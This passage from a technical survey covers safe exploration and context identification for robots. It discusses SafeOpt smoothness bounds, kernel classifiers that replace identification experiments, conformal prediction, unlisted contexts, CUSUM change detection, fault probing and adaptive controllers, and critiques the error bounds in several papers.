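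The safety threshold in the test was only slightly below the function's average value, so a large part of the range was probably unsafe. A machine with a wide safe region might have far fewer violations. But if no failure is acceptable, the designer cannot tune β by trial and error on the machine.

Their first remedy, Real-β-SafeOpt, calculates the noise term properly but still needs B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats the objection and concludes that ordinary engineering knowledge does not currently provide such a limit. Both works propose LoSBO, which avoids B by basing safety on the Lipschitz constant alone. For example, if measurement noise never exceeds e, a reading y at setting a guarantees a margin of at least

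y − e − L × distance

at any other setting. The Gaussian process can still suggest which setting to try next, but safety no longer depends on it.

L is easier to interpret than an RKHS norm because it limits how fast the margin falls as the setting changes. An engineer may be able to derive it from a motor's strength or a vehicle's mass. However, Fiedler and colleagues warn against estimating it from trials, since those trials would already have to be safe. A valid L might also be so large that it allows only tiny steps, for example near the limit of grip, where a small increase in brake force can lock a wheel.

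Other researchers have tried to estimate the norm instead. Baumann and Schön mention this as an open problem for their pendulum method, and both contributed to *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a solution. After each trial, the algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements, calculates their norms, and sets B to a value near the top of the range. A neural network can raise B, but the proof does not rely on the network. As measurements accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the estimate becomes tighter.

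The algorithm can also use a separate norm for each small region, which may be lower than the norm for the whole range and so allow faster exploration. Tokmak and colleagues applied the algorithm to simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum, where it performed better and more safely than earlier methods.

The proof has two error levels, one for the chance that B is too low and one for the chance that the sample of random functions was misleading. Setting both to 1% takes about 660 functions. But the proof assumes that the norm of the true function follows the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. The designer no longer has to guess a number, but must trust that the machine's safety function is typical of those the computer generates, and can't test this by generating more of them.

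*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) estimates a function's RKHS norm without using random functions. The method fits the smoothest curve through a set of exact function values and calculates the curve's norm, which can never exceed the function's norm. As the points become denser, the curve's norm rises towards the function's norm at a rate that depends on how smooth the function is. The method fits a formula to this rise and extrapolates it to zero spacing between the points.

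For example, suppose the squared norm is 7 when the points are 0.4 apart, 8.5 when they are 0.2 apart and 9.25 when they are 0.1 apart. The values follow the line 10 − 7.5 × spacing, so the estimated squared norm is 10. A second algorithm estimates an upper limit by adding up the increases still to come.

This method has a firmer theoretical basis, but it needs exact values and must be able to sample the whole range safely. Those conditions can hold when the function is a computer program, such as a slow controller that an engineer wants to replace with a faster approximation. A robot on an unknown floor has noisy readings and cannot sample the dangerous settings. The method might still provide B from a simulator, if the real safety function is no rougher than the simulated one.

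For a physical probe, a Lipschitz bound derived from the machine's physics currently seems the easiest of these assumptions to defend. It is also the easiest to explain to an engineer who has to approve the test.

### A starting controller that is safe everywhere

All of these methods need a safe starting point. Baumann and Schön require a starting controller that satisfies the constraints with probability at least 1 − δsafe. For a mobile robot on an unknown surface, they suggest a controller that barely moves the robot.

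Starting with a controller that does nothing is reasonable for a robot on a level floor, but an upright pendulum would fall. The starting controller must already balance the pole with any of the weights, so the designer has to solve an easier version of the control problem before the experiment begins.

In some systems, no such controller exists. Suppose that a state x grows by 20% at each step unless the controller counteracts it, and that a technician may have connected the motor backwards:

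x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + b u(k), with b = 1 or b = −1

With u = −q x, the state shrinks only if 1.2 − bq lies between −1 and 1. The gain q must therefore be between 0.2 and 2.2 if b = 1, and between −2.2 and −0.2 if b = −1. No fixed gain works in both cases, and any gain that stabilises one makes the state in the other grow faster than it would with no control.

The robot might still be able to experiment safely if the experiment is short enough. If x starts at 0.1 and must stay below 1, it remains within the limit for 12 steps without any control. A small push during that time could reveal the motor's direction, if its effect stands out from the noise and the robot has enough time left to recover. In some cases, then, a starting period that is safe without control can replace a safe starting controller.

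Even when a safe starting controller exists, it may yield little information. For example, a robot that barely moves collects little information about the floor. Adding a chirp, as Baumann and Schön did, gives more information, but their safety assumption covers only the controller. The chirp changes the machine's commands and therefore its path, which might break a constraint that the controller alone would satisfy.

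Their proof doesn't fill this gap. Their overall theorem promises that "the experiment" is safe with a certain probability, and the word could refer to either the probe or the learning run that follows it. The calculation for a newly identified context has two factors:

probability that the learning run is safe, given the right context × probability of naming the right context

Neither factor concerns the probe. In the theoretical description, the safe controller excites the system by itself, so the starting assumption would cover the probe, but the calculation would still need another factor. If each error level is 1%, for instance, that factor lowers the guarantee from 98% to about 97%. The chirp appears only in the experiments, and the theorem does not bound its effect. The pole never dropped on the real machine, which is good evidence that this chirp is safe with those weights, but it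 does not replace the missing step in the proof.

A chirp needs particular care because it may sweep through a frequency at which the machine responds strongly, and that frequency can differ between contexts.

If the designer has a rough model of each context, one way to complete the argument is to limit the size of the test signal. Suppose the floor robot brakes with u = 0.5v and adds a signal that never exceeds W in either direction. At each step, it keeps a fraction a − 0.5b of its speed, where a depends on drag and b on grip. In all three contexts this fraction is between 0 and 1, so the signal can change the speed by at most

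b W ÷ (1 − a + 0.5b)

This comes to 2W on dry ground, 1.6W on wet ground and 2W on ice. If the starting controller always leaves a speed margin of 0.2, a signal with W up to 0.1 is safe on all three floors.

Without a model, the designer could learn the amplitude limit from runs in known contexts. A technician attaches each weight in turn and starts the chirp at zero amplitude, which the original assumption covers. SafeOpt then increases the amplitude to find the limit for that weight. When the weight is unknown, the designer uses the smallest of these limits as the maximum amplitude. This takes extra runs and again requires the smoothness bound, but it gives the probe its own safety argument.

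## When a sensor reading can replace an experiment

Even a safe experiment takes time and causes wear. On the simulated pendulum, an identification experiment takes as long as the learning run that follows it. Baumann and Schön therefore use the identified context both to choose which controller the robot works on and to label whatever a cheap sensor measured beforehand, such as a photograph of the weight. Once enough photographs have labels, a classifier may recognise a weight from its photograph, without an experiment.

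### Classify first, test if unsure

Each run of their algorithm goes as follows:

1. Take a cheap reading y.
2. For each context c seen so far, estimate the probability pc(y) that c holds given this reading, and calculate an error bound for the estimate.
3. If the estimate minus its error bound exceeds a threshold p_safe for some context, accept that context and skip the experiment.
4. Otherwise, run an identification experiment and match the new trajectory to the stored ones by MMD. If none is close enough, report a new context.
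5. Store the reading and the identified context as a training example.
6. Let SafeOpt try its next controller setting for that context.

At first the robot has no labeled examples, so it has to run an experiment every time. Only experiments produce training labels, so the classifier never learns from its own predictions.

### Why an average error rate is not enough

Only 2% of the floors are icy, so a classifier for the warehouse robot that never predicts "ice" can have an error rate of 2% and still be wrong on every icy floor. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model is right 99% of the time on easy inputs and 50% of the time on hard ones, yet meets its target on average. Whether the robot can skip the test for a particular reading therefore depends on how reliable the classifier is at that reading.

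Baumann and Schön found that existing bounds did not help. One bound on the average risk, designed for tuning classifiers, gave a misclassification risk above 99% when applied to single readings in a synthetic example. Another bound applied to each reading but had to hold for the worst possible measurement errors. A yes/no label can differ from the underlying probability by almost one, so this bound was too wide to be useful.

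### Kernel regression on yes/no labels

Their classifier is a weighted sum of past labels. To estimate the probability of ice, the robot writes 1 for each stored reading that a test labelled as ice and 0 for each of the others. The estimate for a new reading y is

estimated probability = w1 × label 1 + w2 × label 2 + … + wn × label n

with weights w = (K + nλI)⁻¹ Ky

Using a Gaussian kernel to measure similarity, the matrix K contains the similarities between all pairs of stored readings, and Ky contains their similarities to the new reading. The small number λ keeps the estimate from fitting the labels too closely.

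If four stored readings are identical to the new one and three of them have the label "ice", the estimate for "ice" is almost exactly 0.75. If the new reading is unlike anything in the data, the estimate is close to 0 for every context. The error bound is then very large, so the robot runs an experiment.

Baumann and Schön add up three sources of error:

- **Few data.** Even with exact probabilities in place of labels, the robot would have to guess what happens between the stored readings. This error is at most √Γ × ϱ(y), where ϱ(y) grows with the distance from the data. Γ is an assumed limit on the square of the probability function's RKHS norm, the measure of variability that SafeOpt also needs.
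- **Yes/no labels.** A single label says little about a probability, just as one toss of a coin hardly shows whether it is fair. This error shrinks as similar examples accumulate.
- **Wrong labels.** The MMD test names the wrong context with a probability of up to δMMD.

The first bound is only as reliable as the value of Γ. Baumann and Schön estimated Γ = 2 for a smooth function of a single variable, then used the same value for photographs with 1,024 pixels. With a Gaussian kernel and continuous readings, the assumption cannot hold exactly for every context at once, because the contexts' probabilities add up to 1 at every reading and the kernel's function space contains no constant function except zero.

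### Two corrections to the error bound

The second bound depends on how widely a label scatters around its probability. A variable is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ if its extreme values are, in a precise sense, no more likely than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Its *variance proxy*, σ², is always at least as large as its variance.

Baumann and Schön state that σ is at most 1/4 for a yes/no label minus its probability, citing Buldygin and Moskvichova (2013), in *The sub-Gaussian norm of a binary random variable*. But a fair coin, scored 0 or 1, already has a variance of 1/4, so σ must be at least 1/2. It is σ² that is at most 1/4. For a label with probability p, Atouani, Marchal and Arbel (2025), in *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions*, give the exact value as

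σ² = (1 − 2p) ÷ (2 ln((1 − p)/p))

which approaches 1/4 as p approaches 1/2. The theorem behind the bound, from Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, multiplies the noise term by σ, not σ². The correct factor is therefore 1/2, and this part of the error bound should be twice as wide. The journal version repeats the mistake.

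The bound for wrong labels has a more serious problem. In both versions it includes

(1 − δMMD) × (w1 + w2 + … + wn)

The average label error is at most δMMD, but the proof uses 1 − δMMD, which is the probability that the label is right. Close to the data, the weights add up to about 1, so with δMMD = 0.01 the proof's label-error term alone is about 0.99. Subtracting it from an estimate of 1 leaves 0.01, so no reading could replace an experiment.

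Whether an identified label equals c is a yes/no variable, and the probability that it does differs from pc(y) by at most δMMD. The second bound already covers the random variation in this variable, so wrong labels add at most δMMD times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

To see how much the corrections matter, suppose the floor robot has a thermometer that gives exactly the same reading n times, and the test says "ice" each time. This is a favourable case, because real readings vary. With a kernel whose largest value is 1, and with λ = 0.0001 and Γ = 2 as in Baumann and Schön's experiments, the error bound is about

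0.014 + (σ/√n) × √(ln(n + 1) + 2 ln(1/δclass)) + wrong-label term

where δclass is the accepted probability that the bound for yes/no labels fails. If both error levels are 1%, the number of examples needed before the robot can accept "ice" at p_safe = 0.8 is:

| Error bound | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| σ = 1/4, all labels correct | 23 |
| σ = 1/2, all labels correct | 101 |
| σ = 1/2, up to 1% wrong labels | 113 |
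| Wrong-label weight of 0.99, as printed | Never enough |

The calculation assumes that separate tests make independent errors, but every test compares the new trajectory with the same stored recordings. If the recording for ice is unrepresentative, the test may repeatedly give the same wrong label, and testing more trajectories will not correct it.

### What the safety theorem guarantees

Baumann and Schön prove that each run is safe with probability at least

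(1 − δsafe) × p_safe × (1 − δclass) × (1 − δMMD)

where δsafe is the accepted probability that the learning run is unsafe even though the context is right. They assume that the reading affects safety only through the context. With p_safe = 0.8 and every error level at 0.01, the result is 0.8 × 0.99³, or 0.776, compared with 0.98 when the robot runs an experiment instead (leaving aside the risk of the probe).

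A guarantee of 0.776 allows up to 224 failures per 1,000 runs on average. The true failure rate should be much lower, because every run with the wrong context counts as a failure in the proof, even though a controller for the wrong context is often safe. But a designer who needs a guarantee of 95% would have to set p_safe to 0.98, and at these error levels no threshold can raise the guarantee above 97%.

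Baumann and Schön treat p_safe as a tuning parameter that depends on the consequences of a mistake. The designer can calculate it from a payoff table. In the earlier example with only dry ground and ice, the expected regret was 44p for the fast controller and 4(1 − p) for the slow one, where p is the probability of ice. If a perfect test reduces the payoff by 0.5, skipping it is worthwhile only when p is below 1.1% or above 87.5%. The robot should therefore accept "dry" only if its probability is above 98.9%, but can accept "ice" above 87.5%. A single threshold of 0.8 would let the robot use the fast controller with a 20% chance of ice, for an expected payoff of 0 instead of the slow controller's 5.6.

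### Results on the pendulum

On the real pendulum, Baumann and Schön photographed the weight with a smartphone before each run and reduced the picture to 32 × 32 grey pixels. The pole never fell. The error bounds narrowed as the collection grew to 312 images, and the bounds were wide in the few cases the classifier got wrong. Even with all the images, confidence rose above 70% for only one of the two weights. They report using a confidence threshold of p_safe = 0.8 in their examples, so the photographs may have replaced few experiments, or none. The narrowing bounds are also hard to interpret, because the formula as printed could not have produced confidence near 70%.

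The simulation gave the classifier an easier reading, the height of the weight with a small random error. Over 1,000 runs, they compared three approaches:

| Approach | Failures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, ignoring the context | 55 | About 3.5 hours |
| A test before every run | 0 | About 7 hours |
| Classifier, with a test when unsure | 0 | Between the two |

The classifier saved some time, and the saving should grow in longer experiments because most of the testing comes early. The comparison also shows that the theorem is conservative, since ignoring the context completely was safe in 94.5% of runs, well above the guaranteed 77.6%.

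Another simulation by Baumann and Schön had five contexts, with heights of 1, 2, 2.5, 2.75 and 2.875, and a measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.1. They ran 2,000 trials for each value of the threshold p_safe from 0.5 to 0.9. Raising the threshold reduced both the number of mistakes and the number of accepted readings. The classifier made no mistakes for heights that were far apart, even at a threshold of 0.5. It made relatively many for the height of 2.75, although it rarely accepted a reading for that height.

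If the five heights are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the height 2.75 a probability of at most 0.72 for any sensor reading, because the neighbouring heights remain plausible. With a threshold of 0.8, even a correct classifier would never accept this height, so the robot would have to run an experiment each time. More training could not solve this problem, but a better height sensor would help, as would merging the two closest contexts if one controller suits both.

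Classifying images took far more data. With 10,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the classifier could confidently identify a zero, a one and a seven, but it remained uncertain about many other digits. With 1,000 images of ten types of traffic sign, the lower bound barely reached 50% for a single sign. With 10,000, the classifier could also recognise two others confidently. These tests used one example of each digit or sign and assumed that every training label was correct. With the corrected value of σ, even fewer images would pass.

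### Conformal prediction

A designer who cannot justify a value for Γ might prefer *conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s. It works with any classifier and returns a set of possible contexts. In its simplest form, the designer sets aside n labelled examples and scores each by how badly its true label fits the classifier's output. The designer then sorts the scores in ascending order and uses the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff. For a new reading, the set contains every context whose score is at or below the cutoff.

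The conformal prediction set contains the true context with probability at least 1 − α. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) explain in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that this guarantee requires only that the data be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. The robot could then skip the experiment whenever the set contains a single context.

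But this guarantee is an average over all readings. In the warehouse, where 98% of floors are not icy, sets that never contain ice would satisfy it at α = 0.05. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns against relying on sets with one label, because the method does not control their accuracy. Suppose 20% of the sets contain one context and the rest contain all three. The larger sets are never wrong, so the 5% of sets allowed to be wrong can all be single-context sets, which could then be wrong 25% of the time.

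Newer methods control errors among the cases the user selects. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) constructs prediction sets that keep their coverage guarantee for selected cases, and *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) limits the expected share of errors among the sets it reports. For the robot, this could mean identifying the wrong context in at most 5% of the cases where it skips the test, though all of these errors might still occur on ice.

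An average coverage guarantee implies a weaker guarantee for most individual readings. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, proves that if average coverage is at least 1 − α, then coverage is at least 1 − α/δ for at least a share 1 − δ of inputs. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, coverage is at least 80% for at least 95% of readings. The theorem does not identify the remaining readings, so the robot has no way to check whether its current reading is one of them.

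Colombo also derives a tighter bound that uses the variance of coverage across inputs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the estimated variance was about 0.007 at α = 0.05. If that estimate is exact, the tighter bound gives coverage of at least 58% for 95% of inputs, whereas the simpler bound gives 0%.

No method can provide a useful guarantee at every reading without further assumptions. Tibshirani and colleagues derive this known result from classical theory about hypothesis tests. Estimating the probability of a context is no easier, and *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) shows this for yes/no labels. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 everywhere and no two readings are exactly alike. A 90% confidence interval that is valid for every possible distribution must have an average length of at least 0.9, however much data there is.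 Without an assumption about smoothness, examples at nearby readings provide no certain information about the new one. The limit Γ is such an assumption, so Baumann and Schön's method, unlike ordinary conformal prediction, can give a guarantee at the current reading.

Conformal methods can use smoothness too. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) gives more weight to calibration examples near the new input. As the number of examples n grows, the error in coverage falls roughly as

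(ln n ÷ n)^(s/(2s + d))

where s measures smoothness and d is the number of input variables. For a thermometer with s = 1, halving the error takes about eight times as much data. For a picture with 1,024 pixels it would take about 2^1026 times as much, so the designer would first have to reduce the picture to a few numbers. The guarantee is also only approximate for a finite number of examples.

When there are only a few possible contexts, it may be more practical to calibrate separately for each one, an existing alternative that Colombo lists. At α = 0.05, the set would then include ice on at least 95% of icy floors, however rare they are. This guarantee is still an average over readings from icy floors, but it directly limits how often the robot mistakes ice for something else. It requires at least 19 labelled examples from ice, or 99 for α = 0.01.

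The robot should not collect these examples with Baumann and Schön's algorithm, which tests only when the classifier is unsure. The labelled readings would be mostly difficult ones, so they would not be exchangeable with future readings. Their kernel bound does not have this problem, because the theorem by Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe holds even when earlier results determine which readings are labelled. For conformal prediction, the robot could test a random 5% of runs and calibrate only on those. With ice on 2% of floors, however, collecting 19 icy examples would take about 19,000 runs. Deliberately putting the robot on ice would be much quicker, but it works only if that ice looks like the ice the robot will meet at work.

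## Unlisted contexts and contexts that change after the test

A test picks one context from a list, so its result is wrong if the real context isn't listed. Even a correct result describes the context only at the time of the test, and it becomes wrong if the context later changes.

### A floor that is not on the list

Suppose the floor robot brakes on a surface with a grip of 0.55, perhaps wet ground with patches of ice. Its list contains only dry ground (1.0), wet ground (0.8) and ice (0.3). With pulses of size 1, each reading y changes the log-odds of wet ground against ice by

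2(y − 0.55)

The robot soon rules out dry ground. The log odds between wet ground and ice don't change on average, because 0.55 lies exactly halfway between the values for those two surfaces. But each reading shifts the log odds randomly, with a standard deviation of 1 nat, and these shifts accumulate. After 100 pulses the total has a standard deviation of 10 nats, and there is a 65% chance that the robot gives one of the two surfaces odds of more than 99 to 1. A sequential test that stops at those odds takes 20 to 30 pulses on average and is equally likely to end in favor of wet ground or ice.

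*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives the same example with two candidate probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8. Both are equally far from the truth, but a Bayesian who assumes that one of them is correct may still become strongly convinced of one. According to *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), the belief can also alternate between equally good candidates forever.

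If the grip is 0.60, wet ground is slightly closer than ice and gains 0.1 nats per pulse on average. After 1,000 pulses, the robot favours wet ground in more than 99.9% of cases. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states the general result that, with a finite list and independent readings, the belief concentrates on the entry with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, if one entry is strictly closest.

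Assuming the nearest listed context may still be dangerous. From a speed of 2, steady braking with u = 1 stops the robot in 2.5 units of distance on wet ground, but in 3.6 units when the grip is 0.55. A controller that starts to brake 2.6 units before an obstacle therefore stops in time on wet ground but hits the obstacle when the grip is 0.55.

An oil spill with a grip of 0.1 is worse. Each pulse then gives 0.9 nats of evidence for ice over wet ground, compared with 0.5 on real ice, so the probability the robot wrongly assigns to ice rises faster than it would on real ice. Bayes' rule compares the listed contexts only with each other, so if they all fit badly, the poor fit cancels when the robot divides by the total.

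### Allowing the answer "none of these"

The remedy is a goodness-of-fit check, which compares each context with the data rather than with the other contexts. The robot accepts a context only if its average reading lies within 1.96 standard errors (0.98/√n after n pulses) of that context's expected response, and it reports "none of these" if no context passes. On a listed floor, the true context fails this check 5% of the time, so the false alarm rate is at most 5%.

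Nine pulses are usually enough to separate wet ground from ice, but they are too few for this check. Any average between 0.47 and 1.13 would be accepted as wet ground, and any average up to 0.63 as ice. These ranges overlap, so the robot could never answer "none of these" when the average fell between the values for the two surfaces. It needs 52 pulses to recognise the floor with a grip of 0.55 as unlisted 90% of the time, or 72 if the false alarm rate is cut to 1%.

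A false alarm also reduces performance. In the earlier payoff table, the slow controller's payoff on dry ground was 4 lower than the fast one's, so a 5% false alarm rate lowers the average payoff there by at most 0.2 per run, which is a small loss if the alternative is a crash.

The pendulum method of Baumann and Schön can also report an unlisted context, but the threshold from their formula is too loose to reject much with only 50 samples. A designer could instead record many pairs of runs in each known context and choose a threshold that only 5% of the pairs exceed.

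The right response to "none of these" depends on where the reading falls. A fallback that is safe on every listed floor will probably also be safe at a grip of 0.55, which lies between the values for two of those floors. On the oil spill, the robot needs 20 units to stop with u = 1, compared with 6.7 on ice, and nobody has checked the fallback on oil. For readings beyond the worst listed context, it seems safer to stop the robot, if it can still stop, and call a technician.

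### Detecting a change

Suppose the list was complete and the test identified the context correctly, but the floor later freezes. A robot that updates its belief as if the context were fixed will respond far too slowly. After 1,000 pulses on dry ground, it has accumulated about 980 nats of evidence for dry ground over ice. Each pulse on ice removes 0.98 nats on average, so the robot would need another 1,000 pulses to consider ice as likely as dry ground.

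The *cumulative sum (CUSUM)* procedure, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced, avoids this by forgetting old evidence against a change. It keeps a running total W and updates it after every reading:

new W = the larger of 0 and (old W + evidence for the new context against the old one)

Before the change, the evidence is negative on average, so W stays near zero. After the change, it is positive on average, so W rises, and the procedure raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold.

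*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the choice of threshold with a signal whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th reading, against noise with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 2, the procedure detected the change, which is invisible to the eye, 60 readings after it occurred. A threshold of 1 would have allowed faster detection, but it produced a false alarm at reading 112.

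For rare false alarms, the average delay is approximately

ln(average number of readings between false alarms) ÷ KL divergence per reading

For the floor robot with pulses of size 1, this gives:

| Change | Nats per pulse | Delay with one false alarm per 1,000 pulses | Delay with one per 1,000,000 pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry to ice | 0.98 | 7 | 14 |
| Wet to ice | 0.50 | 14 | 28 |
| Dry to wet | 0.08 | 86 | 173 |

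Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay. The separation between the contexts affects the delay much more, and it depends on how the robot brakes. If the robot halves the strength of its braking pulses, every delay in the table becomes four times as long. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) makes the more general point that a controlled system's running policy determines how much information each step provides, and therefore the delay.

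No procedure has the shortest detection delay for every time of change at a given false alarm rate. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, explains that Lorden therefore proposed in 1971 to minimize the worst-case delay. A slightly modified CUSUM procedure is exactly optimal by that standard, though Xie and colleagues call it a pessimistic standard.

### How often to retest

If normal operation gives too little evidence, the robot has to repeat the test on a schedule. Let c be the cost of a test, r the number of changes per hour and L the hourly loss from running the wrong controller. With T hours between tests, a change goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so

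cost per hour ≈ c/T + rLT/2

which is lowest at

T = √(2c ÷ (rL))

The following calculation of how often to retest assumes that changes are rare and the test is reliable. If running a test loses 1 unit, the floor changes once every 100 hours on average, and the wrong controller loses 8 units an hour, the robot should retest every 5 hours. If the floor changes four times as often, the interval only halves.

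The formula does not suit contexts where the first mistake is a crash, because the loss is then not proportional to time. The designer can instead limit the probability that the floor has changed since the last test, which is 1 − e^(−rT). At the same rate of change, keeping this probability below 1% requires a test every hour. When changes have a known cause, such as driving into a cold store, testing at the door is better than testing at fixed intervals.

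### A fault that the current task hides

Scheduled probes matter most for dormant changes, which leave no trace while the present controller runs. Nguyen and Huynh studied such changes in simulated robots whose current task uses only one actuator. At an unknown time, another actuator may lose strength. Later the robot receives a new task that may need this actuator, and until then it can run a few probes without knowing what the task will be. Their method goes as follows:

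1. Send a short pulse to one actuator, and subtract the response expected from a healthy robot.
2. Measure how well the remainder matches the pattern that a known fault would cause, in which the actuator keeps 35% of its strength. The result is the *matched score*.
3. Sort the score into one of five bins, and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of a fault in each actuator, or in none. Choose the next probe by how much it should reduce the expected loss on future tasks, per unit of cost.
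4. If the bin is more probable with a fault in that actuator than without one, use the size of the response to estimate the remaining strength. Otherwise, ignore the size. This condition is the *evidence gate*.
5. After an alarm, run up to two recovery trials to refine the estimate, then increase the commands to the weak actuator.
6. For every possible task, calculate a lower bound on the corrected controller's performance. Deploy the controller if the bound reaches a required level, and use a fallback if not.

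A response half as large as the known fault's, for example, suggests that the actuator has lost 32.5% of its strength instead of 65%, leaving 67.5%. The strength estimate never affects which actuator the method identifies as faulty, which probe it runs next or when it raises an alarm, so, as Nguyen and Huynh prove, a poor model of severity cannot impair the search for the fault's location.

The correction also allows for uncertainty. The method multiplies the actuator's commands by 2.86 if the actuator is known to have 35% of its strength, but by only 2.41 if 20% and 50% are equally likely.

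On average over four simulated robots, with two recovery trials, the results were:

| Choice of probes | Faults detected | Certificate violations |
|---|---|---|
| Matched scores with the gate | 75.6% | 15.4% |
| Largest expected reduction in risk | 59.5% | 17.1% |
| Random | 33.9% | 20.2% |
| Fixed schedule | 32.1% | 21.0% |

The fixed schedule, adapted from work by Yang and colleagues, did no better than random probing. All methods had a false-alarm target of 5%.

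A *certificate violation* means that a deployed controller performed below its calculated lower bound. Nguyen and Huynh set the error level at 10%, so the 15.4% violation rate is about one and a half times what the certificate allows. At this error level, the bound lies three standard deviations below the predicted average, which should limit violations to 10% whatever the shape of the distribution. For a normal distribution, only about 0.1% of results would fall below the bound, so the gap is more serious than it looks. The predictions must therefore have been too optimistic, too confident or both, and the certificate should not be the only basis for deploying a controller that could cause harm.

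Detection also varied between robots. It was 99.5% on a swimming robot with one suspect actuator and 98.5% on a hopping robot with two, but only 16.5% on a humanoid with 16. The risk-based method did better on the humanoid, at 24.0%. The schedule allowed roughly three to seven probes between the fault and the new task, so the humanoid could not test most of its actuators. In a separate experiment that included the humanoid, detection rose from 19.8% with two probes after the fault to 47.5% with four and 68.9% with six. A designer with many suspect actuators and little time needs probes that test several at once, or a shorter list of suspects.

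The method helped most with severe faults. In simulations of a walking robot and a car, it had the lowest regret when the actuator kept 30% of its strength (0.089, against 0.096 for the next best method). At 70% strength it only tied with two simpler methods, because the response to the fault was almost as small as the noise. Another experiment kept the calibration at 35% strength while the true strength varied from 20% to 80%. The corrected controllers did better on faulty robots, but their regret over all trials, including those with healthy robots, was higher than the best alternative's at every severity.

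To measure the effect of the gate, Nguyen and Huynh removed it in tests on two simulated walkers with unfamiliar fault severities:

| Version | Used the fallback | Certificate violations | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the gate | 15% | 29% | 0.080 |
| With the gate | 64% | 27% | 0.083 |

With the gate, the method abstained four times as often, but the violation rate barely changed. If that rate counts only deployed controllers, as the definition suggests, total violations fell from about 25 to 10 per 100 tasks, almost entirely because the method deployed fewer controllers. On these walkers, the certificates that led to deployment still failed almost three times as often as the error level allows.

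These experiments assume a single fault and start each probe from a saved state, which a real robot may be unable to restore. The estimates can also be misleading when an actuator saturates. In a simulated power grid, correcting a severe fault sometimes required a generator to change its output faster than it could.

### Adapting while running

A controller that adapts continuously needs no separate test and no schedule for repeating one. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed an influential version, *RMA*, for a four-legged robot. They trained a walking controller in simulation, giving it a summary of the true friction, payload and other conditions. They then trained a second network to reproduce this summary from the last half-second of motion. On the real robot, the second network updated the summary ten times a second.

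They argued against collecting data first because a robot without a suitable controller might fall and break during the three to five minutes of walking that this could take. Their simulations compared several approaches under conditions that changed about once a second:

| Approach | Success |
|---|---|
| Given the true conditions | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| One robust controller | 62.4% |
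| Estimating the physical properties directly | 56.5% |
| Collecting data first, then adapting | 41.7% |

The comparison was bound to favour fast adaptation, since data collected beforehand went out of date almost immediately. More surprisingly, the fourth row shows that estimating friction and mass was less useful than estimating a summary trained to produce the right action, perhaps because different combinations of properties can require the same action.

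Later work has changed how controllers learn from recent motion. *Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances* (2025) trains its network to predict the robot's next states, so that its summary of recent motion captures more about the dynamics, and then adds this adaptation to a controller that can already follow movements. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a real robot with an adaptive controller kept walking under sudden changes, such as an extra 5 kg on its back, where the version without adaptation failed. The adaptive controller still failed occasionally in the most extreme settings.

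Jung and colleagues score each model in their bank on a window of recent steps, and choosing the window's length involves the same compromise as in a change detector. Noise caused errors when the window was short, and data from before the change caused errors when it was long. The best window they tested had 25 steps. Their method always selects a model from its list, so it cannot report that none of them fits. Every condition in their simulations lay within the range that the list covered.

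Better identification does not always improve control. In *Adaptive-MHE* (2026), a simulated robot crossed onto a floor with different friction. The adaptive method estimated the friction much more accurately than a controller with fixed parameters, but both followed the commanded speed about equally well.

Collecting data first can still be worthwhile when the condition lasts. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), researchers recorded about 30 minutes of real walking for each condition, used it to correct a learned model of the robot, and retrained the controller in the corrected model. The original controller failed every trial, while the retrained one succeeded in four of five trials with a 15 kg payload and in all five on oiled plastic. Half an hour of recording is reasonable if the robot will carry the payload all week, but too long if it is only crossing a puddle.

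Testing before deployment is better when the context outlasts the test, when a few seconds under the wrong controller could cause damage, or when normal operation doesn't reveal the context. Adapting during operation is better when conditions change often, ordinary movement reveals the changes, and the robot can recover from early mistakes. A robot can also combine the two methods by testing before it starts, adapting to small variations, and stopping to test again when a change detector raises an alarm.

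### One input that acts and probes

The same command can test the system and carry out the task, so it is not always necessary to choose between them. A. A. Feldbaum introduced the term *dual control* in 1960 for the trade-off between meeting the immediate goal and learning about the system.

The floor robot can sometimes learn more from the same total braking. Ten pulses of size 0.1 and one pulse of size 1 remove the same speed on a given floor, but the evidence from each pulse grows with the square of its size. The single pulse gives 0.98 nats for telling dry ground from ice, while the ten small ones give 0.098 in total. If the robot has to slow down before a corner anyway, it can use the single pulse to learn more about the floor.

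A dual controller makes this choice by calculation. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) addresses a machine that must find its best operating point while running. It chooses the input that minimizes

expected squared distance from the estimated best point + expected squared error of that estimate

The first term rewards doing the task and the second rewards learning, and the same input affects both.

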